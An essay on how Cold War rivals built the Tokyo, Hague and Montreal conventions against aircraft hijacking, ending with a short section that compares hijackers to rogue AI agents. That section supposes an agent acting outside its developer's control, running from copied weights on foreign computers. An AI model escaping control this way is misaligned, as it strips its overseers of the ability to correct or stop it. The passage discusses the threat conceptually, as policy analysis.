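# How Cold War rivals cooperated against aircraft hijacking, and whether rogue AI agents would unite rivals in the same way

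## Hijacking during the Cold War and why states first tolerated it

Aircraft hijacking is the seizure or forced diversion of an aircraft in flight by someone on board. During the Cold War it was a diplomatic problem as much as a criminal one, because hijackers usually wanted to reach a country on bad terms with the one they had left. For about twenty years the governments that received them mostly let them stay, but this changed between 1963 and 1973. States that agreed on little else negotiated the Tokyo, Hague and Montreal conventions through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil air transport. The United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, also made a separate agreement with each other.

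An aircraft's state of registration is the country where it is registered. When a hijacker forces the aircraft to land abroad, that state can request extradition, the handover of a suspect to another country for trial. The country of landing may refuse, and it may grant political asylum, the protection a state gives a foreigner who flees persecution at home. A haven state is a country where hijackers land and can expect shelter or light punishment. Many extradition treaties contain a political offence exception, which lets a government refuse to hand over people whose crimes were political, and most early hijackers stayed free because of it.

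### Escapes from Eastern Europe

Communist governments took power across Eastern Europe after the Second World War and closed their borders to people who wanted to leave. Some left by air. In July 1947 a group of Romanian army officers seized an airliner on a domestic flight from Bucharest, shot the flight engineer dead when he resisted, and landed in Turkey. According to Guinness World Records, in *First hijack of an aircraft*, Turkey arrested them and sent them back to Romania, where a court convicted their leader of murder. If that short account is right, this was the first hijacking of an airliner, and one of the few early ones in which the hijackers were sent back.

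In April 1948, 20 of the 26 people on board a Czechoslovak DC-3, including three crew members, hijacked it to an air base in the American zone of Germany (Aviation Safety Network, *Unlawful Interference Douglas DC-3*, 1948). That June, anti-communists hijacked a Bulgarian airliner to Istanbul, and the pilot died in the struggle (Aviation Safety Network, *Unlawful Interference Junkers Ju-52*, 1948). In *Aircraft Hijacking*, the American legal scholar Alona Evans (1969) counted seven successful hijackings worldwide in 1948, seven in 1949 and three in 1950, years of political turmoil in Czechoslovakia and China.

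The most spectacular escape came on 24 March 1950, when three Czechoslovak airliners bound for Prague from Bratislava, Brno and Moravska Ostrava landed near Munich with 85 people aboard. On the flight from Brno, the copilot and the radio operator held pistols to the captain's head for more than an hour. TIME (1950) reported that sixteen people had been in on the plot and that ten others claimed refuge after landing. The remaining 59 people and the three aircraft returned to Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government demanded the return of eight people, including crew members, to try them for kidnapping and endangering the passengers, as the Gisborne Herald reported in *Prague Demands Return of Eight Who Left by Air* (1950). It also put two armed security agents on every flight of the state airline, one in the cockpit and one among the passengers, and purged pilots who had served in Britain's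 Royal Air Force, according to *They Flew to Exile after 1950* (2011) on the historical website Free Czechoslovak Air Force.

American officials returned the aircraft and anyone who wished to leave, but let the hijackers stay. After another Czechoslovak airliner landed in West Germany, they explained in a State Department telegram to the embassy in Prague (1953) that those who stayed had freely requested and received asylum, and that the United States had no legal obligation to return political refugees. Its 1925 extradition treaty with Czechoslovakia did not apply in the American zone of Germany. The treaty also excluded political offences and let the state receiving a request decide which offences were political. Where no treaty applied, the United States recognised no duty to extradite. A Czechoslovak crew could collect the aircraft, and Prague would pay for its storage and maintenance.

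A Swiss court reached the same result in a case that began in October 1951, when the Yugoslav airline pilot Ivan Kavic put his wife and young son on his own flight and, TIME reported, forced his copilot at pistol point to fly to Zurich. Yugoslavia requested the extradition of Kavic and two other crew members for coercing their colleagues, endangering public transport and misappropriating the aircraft. The Swiss Federal Court refused (*In re Kavic, Bjelanovic and Arsenijevic*, 1952). It accepted that leaving Yugoslavia illegally was not a purely political offence. But it reasoned that motive and circumstances could give an ordinary crime a political character, and that Swiss law barred extradition if this outweighed the crime's ordinary criminal character.

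Earlier Swiss judgments had required the act to be part of a struggle for political power. The court dropped this requirement, reasoning that such a struggle was practically hopeless in a totalitarian state, so opponents could only flee, and that those who fled deserved asylum as much as those who fought. The judges then weighed the harm against the purpose. They found that the offences against the other crew members "were not very serious", while the political freedom and even the existence of the accused were at stake.

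That last step limited the ruling, which excused a hijacking in which nobody was badly hurt but did not guarantee the same treatment to someone who killed a flight engineer. In most of these cases, though, granting asylum did the receiving country very little harm. The plane and the unwilling passengers went home within days, a hostile government bore the loss, and the refugees were evidence that people wanted to get out. Communist governments were right that the means were criminal, but they did not apply the principle evenly either. By 1973 Cuba had refused to extradite hijackers to Mexico, and North Korea had refused to extradite them to Japan.

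### From Cuba to Florida, and back

The same practice crossed the Atlantic in 1958, during the last year of Fulgencio Batista's rule in Cuba. Pilots whom his government ordered to fly over rebel-held territory began landing in Florida instead. In April 1958, one captain took a domestic flight to Miami. The United States gave him and two crew members asylum, and his twelve passengers returned to Cuba. After Fidel Castro's victory, those who fled were his opponents, often former agents of Batista. The Harvard Crimson reported that four of them forced a Cuban airliner carrying nineteen passengers to fly to Miami on 16 April 1959.

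Porat (2024), in *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States*, describes the diversion of twelve aircraft between April 1959 and the summer of 1961. The Cuban government put armed soldiers on its flights, much as Czechoslovakia had done, and gunfights broke out in the air. In one case the hijackers killed a guard, and American officials still granted all nine asylum. The Swiss judges had weighed the violence against the motive, but American officials now seemed to treat fleeing Castro as sufficient reason for asylum.

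On 1 May 1961 a passenger on a National Airlines flight from Miami to Key West ordered the pilot to fly to Havana. It was the first recorded hijacking of a US-registered aircraft, according to the economist William Landes in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. More attempts followed that summer, and in September Congress made aircraft piracy a federal crime, with a minimum sentence of twenty years and a maximum of death. The United States still welcomed hijackers arriving from Cuba. According to Porat, the Kennedy administration regarded people who hijacked planes to the United States as refugees and those who hijacked them to Cuba as criminals. Cuba's proposal that each country send hijackers back did not lead to an agreement that year.

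### How many hijackings there were

For several years the contradiction did little damage because hijackings were rare, but they became common in 1968. The yearly totals below, from a second article titled *Aircraft Hijacking* (Evans, 1973), include failed attempts.

| Year | World | Aircraft registered in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 10 | 4 |
| 1962 | 3 | 2 |
| 1963 | 1 | 0 |
| 1964 | 2 | 1 |
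| 1965 | 5 | 4 |
| 1966 | 4 | 0 |
| 1967 | 6 | 1 |
| 1968 | 35 | 20 |
| 1969 | 88 | 37 |
| 1970 | 83 | 23 |
| 1971 | 48 | 23 |
| 1972 | 58 | 30 |
| Total | 343 | 145 |

In the five years from 1968 there were 312 hijackings or attempts, about one every six days. Evans classified 236 of the 343 cases since 1961 as international.

Other compilers give slightly different figures, but the pattern is still a handful of cases a year until 1967 and then dozens. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) lists 22 American cases for 1968 and 40 for 1969, where Evans has 20 and 37. Five of the agency's 22 cases in 1968 involved private aircraft, which Landes leaves out. For 1970, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, in *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), has 74 airline hijackings worldwide, against Evans's 83. Some lists cover only successful hijackings,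 and compilers disagree about what counts as success and where a hijacking begins. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) points out that the aviation agency's data include a man whom police catch on the bridge to the aircraft but not one whom they catch at the ticket counter.

### Escape, hostage-taking and the aircraft as a projectile

The totals combine acts with different purposes. In *Article Review 121*, the political scientist Danielle Gilbert (2019) sorts hijackings by how the hijacker wants to use the aircraft.

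In an escape, the hijacker uses the aircraft as transport and threatens the pilot. If the pilot complies, everyone else can expect to land unharmed. Kavic's flight to Zurich was such an escape.

Hijackers who take hostages use the passengers to put pressure on someone else, usually a government official who is far from the aircraft. In July 1968 three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a Marxist militant group, diverted an Israeli airliner bound from Rome to Tel Aviv to Algiers. Algeria kept the aircraft for about six weeks, and the hijackers' group held twelve Israeli men as hostages. Israel eventually released sixteen Arab prisoners in what it called a humanitarian gesture.

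Hijackers who use the aircraft as a projectile have no demands for anyone to meet. The best-known example is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Governments had tolerated hijackings by people trying to escape because the danger ended when the plane landed. When hijackers took hostages, the danger continued after landing while they bargained. The passengers might come from a dozen countries, and the government facing the demand might have no connection with the airline. Ransoms also rewarded hijacking. In February 1972 the German airline Lufthansa paid the Popular Front five million dollars in South Yemen. Research gave some reason to fear imitation. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for transport led on average to 0.75 further attempts, and each successful extortion to two.

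Sheltering hijackers also became less attractive to governments. In September 1970 the Popular Front hijacked several Western airliners at once, took most of them to a desert airstrip in Jordan, and left the king with hundreds of hostages on his territory. In July 1973 Iraq, Bahrain, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia all refused to let a hijacked Japanese aircraft land. Sheltering a hijacker in 1950 had meant helping a refugee and hurting a rival, but by the early 1970s it might encourage another group to hijack the host country's own airliners.

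American opinion had changed as well. In September 1968 a Boston newspaper could still joke about hijacking, with a cartoon in which a passenger notices that the stewardesses have changed into Cuban costumes. A year later Evans called hijacking "a vicious form of Russian roulette" for crews and airlines, and a court had fined a Boston passenger 200 dollars for asking a stewardess how long the flight to Cuba took. In November 1972 three fugitives who had seized an American DC-9 threatened to crash it into the nuclear installation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They were taking hostages for ransom, but their threat showed officials that an airliner could be used as a weapon, almost thirty years before the September 11 attacks.

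For most of the period in which governments were negotiating against hijackers, the typical hijacker of an American airliner still wanted transport to Cuba. According to Landes, 96 per cent of these hijackers were trying to get there in 1969, 73 per cent in 1970 and 64 per cent in 1971. The share fell to 25 per cent only in 1972. Fear had grown because the worst hijackings had become worse, and a haven state could no longer be sure that they would happen only to other countries.

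### The comparison with rogue AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software and networks. A rogue AI agent acts outside the control of its developer and operator, towards ends that neither authorised. Once someone or something has copied its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model) to other computers, the model can run there, even in a country hostile to the developer's own.

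Many harmful agents are not rogue in this sense. If a criminal gang uses an agent to break into a bank, the agent is doing what its operator wants, and the police are looking for people. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, the news agency AAP reported in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If an intelligence service uses the agent, the attack is an act of a state, and the victim will treat it as one. With a rogue agent, there may be nobody behind the act. Specialists already treat these problems separately. Computer Weekly's account of the same safety report separates malicious use from malfunction and loss of control, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk.

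A government under attack may be unable to tell which of the three it faces. Hijackings posed a milder form of this problem. In 1961 members of Congress accused Castro of organising the seizures of American aircraft, while Cuban officials blamed the CIA for the seizures of Cuban ones, even though the hijackers had landed in plain view and the authorities could question them. The authorities would have no such chance to see or question an agent running on rented computers in several countries. Rival governments might come to see rogue agents as a nuisance that threatens them all, as they came to see hijackers, or each might suspect the other of having sent them.

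## What the Tokyo, Hague and Montreal conventions require

Before 1963, a government could find that it had no law under which to punish a hijacker. Most criminal law applies only within a country's borders, and an airliner may cross several borders in one flight. In 1956, an English judge heard a case about raw opium on a British aircraft flying between Bahrain and Singapore. He found no offence that the court could try, because the drug regulations covered only acts in England. *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft* (Lloyd Jones, 1982), a guide for Commonwealth governments considering joining the treaties, describes the case.

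The old law of piracy was little help against hijacking. Any state may try a pirate wherever it catches one, but the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas limits piracy to violence for private ends, outside any country's territory, and apparently to attacks by one ship or aircraft on another. Most hijackers had political aims, many struck in a country's airspace, and nearly all were already aboard the aircraft they seized.

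### Tokyo, 1963: return the aircraft

The Tokyo Convention of 14 September 1963 mostly covers ordinary crime and disorder in the air. Article 3 addresses the opium problem by allowing the state where an aircraft is registered to try offences committed on board, and requiring it to extend its courts' jurisdiction to cover them. Other articles allow the commander to restrain a dangerous passenger, put that person off at the next stop, or hand a suspected serious offender to the authorities on landing.

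The treaty devotes one article to hijacking, Article 11, which the United States and Venezuela proposed. It applies when someone on board uses force or threats to seize an aircraft in flight or wrongfully control it. Every party must then take "all appropriate measures" to restore control to the lawful commander. The state where the aircraft lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable, and must return the aircraft and cargo to whoever is entitled to them.

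The duties concerning the hijacker are much lighter. Under Article 13, the state of landing must hold a preliminary enquiry at once, and must take the suspect into custody if it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it. It may hold the suspect only for as long as it reasonably needs to start criminal or extradition proceedings. It must notify the state of registration and the suspect's own country, and tell them whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction, which it may decline to do.

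The Tokyo Convention does not oblige states to make hijacking a crime, and under Article 16 it creates no duty to extradite. Article 15 leaves a hijacker free to travel on to a destination of his choice unless the state of landing needs him for legal proceedings. A state that does not want to admit him may send him back to his own country or to the place where his journey began, but it does not have to. Under Article 2, the treaty neither authorises nor requires action over offences against penal laws "of a political nature", unless safety requires it.

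The Tokyo Convention therefore codified what many governments were already doing. If it had applied to the Czechoslovak airliners that landed near Munich in 1950, American officials could still have let the hijackers stay once they had held an enquiry and reported to Prague.

The Tokyo Convention needed only twelve ratifications to take effect, but getting them took six years. It came into force on 4 December 1969, almost two years into the wave of hijackings that began in 1968.

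### The Hague, 1970: extradite or prosecute

Governments signed the Hague Convention on 16 December 1970, and it came into force on 14 October 1971. Article 9 kept Tokyo's duties to restore control of the aircraft and to return the passengers and the aircraft. The convention also added rules about the hijacker.

Under Article 1 of the Hague Convention, a person on board an aircraft in flight commits an offence by unlawfully seizing or exercising control of it through force, the threat of force or any other form of intimidation. Attempting this or being an accomplice on board is also an offence. The flight begins when the crew close the external doors after boarding and ends when someone opens one of them to let people off. The convention covers domestic flights if the aircraft takes off or actually lands outside its state of registration. It would have covered the Czechoslovak flights of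 1950, which were bound for Prague and landed in Germany.

The definition has some odd gaps, which Lloyd Jones describes in *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, the chapter on the treaty in the Commonwealth Secretariat's guide. It excludes crew members who divert their own aircraft without threatening anyone, so the Cuban captain who flew to Miami in 1958 might not have been a hijacker in this sense. It also excludes a crew that takes a bribe to change course, a person who smuggles guns aboard and gets off before departure, and a person on the ground who threatens by radio to set off a bomb. An attempt at the conference to include accomplices on the ground failed.

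Article 2 requires each state to make the offence "punishable by severe penalties". The treaty sets no minimum, so a country could choose a far shorter term than the twenty-year minimum Congress had set for the United States in 1961 and still call it severe.

Article 4 of the Hague Convention sets out which states must be able to try a hijacker. The state where the aircraft is registered must give its courts that power, and so must the state where the aircraft lands with the hijacker still on board. If an airline leases an aircraft without a crew, the state where the airline has its main place of business must do the same. Any party where the hijacker is later found must also be able to try him if it does not extradite him to one of those states.

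This was a large extension of criminal law, because a country's only connection with a hijacking might be that the suspect was found there months later. The duty applies even if the hijacker's own country, the country where the aircraft is registered and the country it was flying over have not joined the treaty. To comply, Britain passed the Hijacking Act 1971, which made it a crime, with a few exceptions, for a person of any nationality to hijack an aircraft registered in any country, anywhere in the world.

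Article 6 repeats Tokyo's rules on custody and the preliminary enquiry, including the condition that the circumstances warrant detention. The Commonwealth Secretariat guide describes that condition as hard to explain, because the next article seems to require states to hold the suspect in some way in every case.

Article 7 is the central provision of the Hague Convention. A state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite him or, "without exception whatsoever", submit the case to its own authorities for prosecution. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute.

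### Why submitting a case is less than trying it

A state that refuses to extradite a suspect must submit the case to its prosecutors, who then decide whether to prosecute as they would for "any ordinary offence of a serious nature" under that country's law. The rule is usually called "extradite or prosecute", but it does not require the state to prosecute anyone.

Prosecutors often drop serious cases because the evidence is weak, and it may well be weak in a hijacking. The best witnesses are the crew and passengers, but Article 9 requires the state of landing to help them continue their journey as soon as practicable. Article 10 obliges the parties to help each other with criminal proceedings, so the witnesses' governments should send statements and evidence. But in the cases that mattered most in the Cold War, a prosecutor in one bloc would be relying on the police of the other.

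Even if prosecutors bring charges, the court may acquit the hijacker or pass a light sentence, since Article 2 covers only the penalties available in law. A state can therefore carry out all these steps honestly without the hijacker ever going to prison.

A stricter duty to hold a trial would have forced prosecutors to bring cases they expected to lose, and a duty to convict would have made the trial a sham. The Commonwealth Secretariat guide accepts that asking states to give up their discretion over whether to prosecute would perhaps be unreasonable. Because states must make that decision as they would for any ordinary serious crime, the guide expects them to prosecute in the vast majority of cases, and concludes that "no hijacker can find refuge" in any country that has joined.

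The Hague Convention's requirement that prosecutors treat hijacking like any serious ordinary crime works best where they decide independently of ministers. A government that controls its prosecutors can submit a case to them and then have them drop it, and a foreign government would struggle to prove that they had applied a special standard. The requirement still gives an aggrieved state grounds for complaint. If prosecutors would normally charge a man who threatened a bus driver with a pistol, their government has to explain why they let a hijacker go. Article 11 also requires the parties to report the results of any proceedings to ICAO's council, so a state that drops a case is supposed to tell the others.

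### Motive, political offences and asylum

In 1952 the Swiss Federal Court let Ivan Kavic stay because his reasons for taking the airliner to Zurich outweighed the harm he had done. Such reasons have no bearing on whether someone has committed the offence under the Hague Convention, because Article 1 defines it by what a person does on board. A refugee, a revolutionary and an extortionist who each hold a gun to a pilot's head all commit the same offence.

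Motive still matters for extradition, but Article 8 of the Hague Convention makes extradition easier in several ways. It adds hijacking to the list of extraditable crimes in every existing extradition treaty between the parties, and they promise to include it in future ones. If a state extradites only under a treaty and has none with the requesting country, it may use the Convention as the legal basis. Since many extradition treaties cover only crimes committed on the requesting state's territory, the parties also agree to treat a hijacking as if it had happened in the state where the aircraft is registered, as well as where it took place.

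But the requested state's other conditions for extradition still apply, and in many countries these include the political offence exception, which the treaty does not remove. The Eastern bloc's delegates argued for compulsory extradition, but the conference did not adopt it.

Under these rules Switzerland could still have refused to send Kavic back to Yugoslavia. It would then have had to put his case before Swiss prosecutors, who could not have decided that his wish to escape meant there was no hijacking. A judge might have considered that wish in sentencing. It might even have given him a defence, because Article 1 covers only someone who acts "unlawfully". According to the Commonwealth Secretariat guide, this word excludes conduct with a legal excuse or justification, but it is unclear which country's law decides what counts as one. A court that accepted necessity as a defence for people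 fleeing persecution could acquit a hijacker without breaking the treaty.

None of the three conventions mentions asylum, so a state may try a hijacker, imprison him and let him stay after his release. Before 1970, governments tended not to try a hijacker if they thought he deserved protection from the country he had fled. Under the Hague Convention, a state can still grant him asylum instead of sending him home, but it must submit his case for prosecution.

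### Montreal, 1971: bombs, sabotage and false information

The Hague Convention did nothing about people who attacked aircraft without trying to take them over. By ICAO's estimate, explosives on board had destroyed 22 aircraft and killed more than 400 people between 1949 and 1970. Two separate incidents on 21 February 1970 led ICAO to call an extraordinary assembly that June, and the assembly ordered a draft treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Convention on 23 September 1971, and it came into force on 26 January 1973. Its text, in the United Nations' *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1975), covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally does one of the following:

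- commits violence against a person on board an aircraft in flight, if this is likely to endanger the aircraft
- destroys an aircraft in service, or damages it so that it cannot fly or is likely to be unsafe in flight
- places a device or substance on an aircraft in service that is likely to do the same
- destroys, damages or interferes with air navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight
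- passes on information that he knows to be false and thereby endangers an aircraft in flight

Under the Montreal Convention, neither the offender nor an accomplice has to be on board. The convention therefore covers someone who carries a bomb onto an aircraft and then leaves, which the Hague Convention does not. An aircraft is in service from the start of preparations for a particular flight until 24 hours after it lands, so some sabotage in a hangar between flights is not covered. Lloyd Jones regrets this limit but thinks a bomb planted earlier would count if it was still there when the aircraft entered service.

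The Montreal Convention copies most of the Hague Convention's provisions. The duty to set severe penalties, the rules on custody and extradition, and the duty to extradite or prosecute are the same or nearly the same. Article 7 has the same wording in both treaties, and therefore the same loophole. Libya later invoked the choice between extradition and prosecution when Western governments demanded that it hand over the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing of 1988.

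Because an attacker might now be on the ground, the state where the offence takes place must also be able to try it. States must also "endeavour to take all practicable measure" to prevent these offences, a duty so loosely worded that it is hard to breach. Article 12 could be more demanding. A state with reason to believe that someone will commit one of these offences must pass the relevant information to the countries concerned, even if one of them is a rival. But it does so in accordance with its national law, which may well protect intelligence secrets.

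The Montreal Convention's rule on jurisdiction over suspects found in a state's territory is narrower than the Hague Convention's. Even a state with no other link to the crime must be able to try such a suspect for violence on board, destroying an aircraft or planting a bomb. The treaty does not require this for attacks on navigation facilities or for false information, although Article 7 applies to all five offences. A state might therefore have to submit a false-information case to its prosecutors even though its courts had no power to hear it.

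### One hijacking under all three treaties

Suppose a citizen of state C draws a pistol aboard an airliner registered in state A while it is in flight. He shoots and wounds a crew member and forces the pilot to land in state B, where he asks for asylum. State A demands his extradition. All three states have joined all three conventions.

| Treaty | What B must do | What B may still refuse to do |
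|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Take appropriate measures to restore control to the commander; let the passengers and crew continue; return the aircraft and cargo; hold an enquiry; detain the hijacker if the circumstances warrant it; inform A and C | Extradite him; prosecute him; make hijacking a crime; expel him |
| The Hague | Carry out similar duties towards the aircraft, the passengers and the suspect; make hijacking a crime with severe penalties; give its courts power to try him; extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors; help other parties with criminal proceedings; report to ICAO | Extradite him, if it submits the case; charge him, if its prosecutors would drop a comparable serious case; send him home after a trial |
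| Montreal | Treat the shooting as a separate offence, with the same choice between extradition and submission to prosecutors; pass on any advance warning it had | The same as under The Hague |

The Montreal Convention applies to the example only because of the shooting, which was likely to endanger the aircraft. If the passenger had only shown his pistol and the pilot had obeyed, the Hague Convention would have covered the case and the Montreal Convention would probably have added nothing.

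The Hague Convention does not require State C, the hijacker's own country, to have jurisdiction over him, but C may claim it under its own law. If B releases him and he goes home, C must extradite him or submit the case, because he is now in its territory. If A and C both ask B for him, B may choose between them, because the conference did not take up an American proposal to give the state of registration priority.

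In a variation on this case, the man from C never boards. He hides a bomb in the hold while A's aircraft is refuelling in B, and later threatens by radio to detonate it unless the pilot changes course. Tokyo's article on hijacking and the Hague Convention do not apply, because both cover only acts by a person on board. Under the Montreal Convention, B must extradite him or submit the case for prosecution, because he planted the bomb on its territory in an aircraft that was in service.

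### Disputes, depositaries and the states that joined

State A may believe that B's prosecutors dropped the case on orders from above. Under Article 12 of the Hague Convention, A must first try to negotiate and can then ask for arbitration. If the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration, either may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

But a state may declare on signing or joining that this procedure does not bind it, and the other parties are then not bound by it in disputes with that state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* lists such reservations by 25 parties, including the Soviet Union, China and Cuba. The Tokyo and Montreal conventions allow the same opt-out. A government could therefore accept the duty to extradite or prosecute without letting foreign judges decide whether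 it had fulfilled that duty. The conventions also set no penalty for a state that breaks them.

A treaty's depositary keeps the original text and receives the documents of states that join. ICAO is the depositary for the Tokyo Convention. The Hague and Montreal conventions each have three depositaries, the Soviet, British and American governments, and a state can submit its documents in Moscow, London or Washington. This arrangement helped because Cold War governments disagreed about which other governments were legitimate.

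Only members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies could join the Tokyo Convention, and East Germany belonged to neither in 1971. The Hague Convention was open to all states. The United Nations' *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1973) records that East Germany deposited its ratification only in Moscow, and that the government in Taiwan, calling itself the Republic of China, deposited its own only in Washington. Neither superpower had to accept a ratification from a government it refused to recognise.

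Some states added declarations for the same purpose. When Beijing joined in 1980, it declared Taiwan's signature and ratification void. Kuwait ratified in 1979 and stated that it was not recognising Israel and that no treaty relations would arise between them. On that view, Kuwait would owe Israel nothing under the treaty if someone forced an Israeli airliner to land there. Declarations like these let enemies sign up to the same rules, but the rules then did not apply between some of the pairs of states most likely to need them.

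The two superpowers joined the Hague Convention within days of each other. The United States deposited its ratification in Washington on 14 September 1971 and in Moscow on 23 September, and the Soviet Union deposited its own in Washington, Moscow and London on 24 September. The Soviet Union ratified the Montreal Convention on 19 February 1973 but did not join the Tokyo Convention, the mildest of the three, until 3 February 1988, according to ICAO. The delay made little difference on hijacking, because Article 9 of the Hague Convention repeats the substance of Tokyo's Article 11.

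China joined in the opposite order, Tokyo on 14 November 1978 and then The Hague on 10 September 1980. *Verdrag tot bestrijding van wederrechtelijke gedragingen*, the Dutch Treaty Database's record for Montreal, lists China's declaration with the same September date.

Around 1980 Lloyd Jones counted 106 parties to the Tokyo convention, 100 to The Hague and 96 to Montreal. Membership has since become nearly universal. The Thai civil aviation authority's *Convention on Offences and Certain Other Acts Committed on Board Aircraft* (CAAT, 2019) lists 187 parties to Tokyo, and The Hague now has 187 as well. Governments have also updated the older rules through a convention agreed in Beijing in 2010, which covers the same subject as Montreal and came into force in 2018, and a 2014 protocol amending Tokyo, which has been in force since 2020.

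Some haven states joined the conventions late. Algeria, where the hijackers of the Israeli airliner landed in 1968, joined the Hague Convention in 1995. North Korea, which had refused to extradite hijackers to Japan, joined it in 1983. Cuba had still not joined the Montreal Convention in 1975 or the Tokyo Convention in 1981, and it joined the Hague Convention only on 27 November 2001. During the years when most hijackers of American aircraft wanted to go to Havana, the Cuban government had no duty under the Hague Convention to extradite or prosecute them.

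## How Washington and Moscow came to support the same rule

In 1953 American officials told Prague that the United States had no duty to return people who had hijacked Czechoslovak airliners. The Soviet Union joined neither the Tokyo Convention nor ICAO in the 1960s, and mostly treated hijacking as a Western problem. Yet at the Hague conference in December 1970, American and Soviet diplomats both argued that hijacking was a serious crime whatever its motive. By then, hijackers had taken aircraft from both countries and found shelter abroad.

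### The American reversal

The American change of mind began with Cuba. John Volpe, Nixon's transportation secretary, and John Stewart, a government lawyer and delegate at The Hague, wrote in *Aircraft Hijacking* (1970) that the laws Congress passed in 1961 lost their force once hijackers had found a haven that American courts could not reach. The threat of a long prison sentence does not deter hijackers who expect never to come home.

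In September 1968 ICAO's assembly, the meeting of all its member states, decided that the Tokyo Convention's rules on returning aircraft and passengers were not a complete remedy. It asked ICAO's council, the smaller body that runs the organisation between assemblies, to study other measures. That winter the United States began pressing for a treaty that would deny hijackers asylum.

Thirteen countries discussed the American ideas in an ICAO subcommittee in February 1969. The American delegates proposed that any country holding the hijacker of a commercial airliner must extradite him to the country where the airliner was registered, unless he was a citizen of the country holding him. No other delegation supported this. The Americans then suggested that countries should at least stop treating hijacking as a political offence when they considered extradition, and only Colombia agreed. Only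 Colombia and Nigeria backed an American proposal to make the new treaty itself a legal basis for extradition. Most of the other delegations wanted to make hijacking punishable but leave extradition to existing treaties and practice.

The original American proposal would have reversed the policy of 1950. Had it applied then, American officials would have had to send the Czechoslovak pilots back from Munich. But by 1969 the United States no longer governed a zone of Germany, and hijackers from Eastern Europe were landing in countries such as Austria, Denmark and West Germany. Those governments would have had to return the refugees to help solve a problem that was then mainly American, which probably explains much of the resistance to the proposal.

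The Americans' fallback position was closer to their old policy. It would have let a country refuse extradition if it believed the requesting government had political motives, provided it passed the case to its own prosecutors. American officials could have used that exception to keep a Czechoslovak refugee, but Cuban officials could have used it just as easily to keep an American one.

Washington also negotiated with individual countries. In 1970 it signed extradition treaties with New Zealand, France, Spain and Italy, among others. Poulantzas (1971), in *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a study based on the conference documents, writes that these treaties were meant to establish a presumption that hijacking was an ordinary crime. All the partners he names were friendly governments, but the hard cases were between enemies. Before the Hague conference,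 countries had very rarely extradited a hijacker who asked for asylum, and when they did, it was nearly always to a government they got on with. Yugoslavia sent three men back to Algeria in 1970, and Saudi Arabia returned two brothers to Egypt after King Faisal intervened.

In March 1970 ICAO's legal committee approved the kind of draft treaty the majority had wanted. It would require countries to make hijacking punishable, but let them keep their usual discretion over whether to prosecute or extradite.

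### Why Moscow had stayed outside

Soviet courts punished hijackers severely long before the Soviet Union took an interest in treaties on hijacking. In the early 1960s, one court sentenced two Armenians to death for trying to hijack a Soviet aircraft in September 1961. But the historian Erik Scott points out in the University of Kansas' *First Soviet hijacking triggers insights into Cold War boundaries* (2019) that most hijackers of the period were leaving capitalist countries for socialist ones. Soviet officials saw this as a symptom of discontent in the West. They also tacitly supported some hijackers, including factions of the Palestine Liberation Organization.

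Joining the international effort would have meant accepting rules that other governments had helped to write. In a review of Scott's research, Gilbert quotes Scott's explanation that the Soviet Union stayed out to "maintain sovereignty" in deciding what counted as air piracy.

In the spring of 1970, hijackers began seizing aircraft from the Soviet Union's allies in quick succession. On 5 May a man hijacked a Czechoslovak airliner to Linz in Austria. In June a married couple forced another to land in Munich, and a Polish hijacker reached Copenhagen. Two other men failed to hijack a Polish airliner on 10 June.

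Western courts convicted the hijackers who reached the West, but the sentences must have seemed light to the governments they had fled. Poulantzas records one year in prison for the man who landed in Linz, two and a half years and eighteen months for the couple in Munich, and six years for the Pole in Denmark. In the same year, American judges sentenced airliner hijackers to 15 years, 25 years and life. On punishment, the United States was closer to the Soviet Union than to its European allies, although only Soviet courts were imposing death sentences for attempted hijackings.

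### June 1970: Leningrad and Montreal

On 15 June 1970 Soviet police arrested a group of people before they boarded a small AN-2 aircraft in Leningrad, which they planned to take over and fly to Sweden. Eleven of them, nine of them Jewish, later stood trial together. Soviet Jews who wanted to emigrate usually could not get permission.

The next day ICAO opened an extraordinary assembly in Montreal. Eleven West European governments had asked for it after the two bomb explosions of 21 February, one of which killed 47 people on a Swiss airliner. Ninety-one of ICAO's 119 members came, and the Soviet Union sent a delegation although it was not yet a member. The losses in Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had begun weeks earlier, are a more plausible influence on that decision than the Leningrad arrests. The arrests can hardly have been the reason, because governments do not usually organise a delegation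 overnight.

ICAO counted 118 hijackings or attempts and 14 acts of sabotage or armed attack between January 1969 and June 1970. The incidents involved airlines from 47 countries and passengers of 83 nationalities, and killed 96 people. The assembly asked governments to prosecute offenders under their own laws until a treaty was ready. The conference to negotiate that treaty was due to meet at The Hague in December.

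### September 1970: Dawson's Field

On 6 September the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine tried to hijack four airliners. Its members took an American and a Swiss aircraft to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip near Zarqa in Jordan. Others took a Pan American jumbo jet to Beirut, where they took on more explosives, and then to Cairo, where they blew it up after the passengers had left. On an Israeli flight from Amsterdam to New York, the crew killed one hijacker and captured the other, Leila Khaled, who had helped hijack an airliner to Damascus the year before. Three days later the Popular Front brought a British airliner to Dawson's Field.

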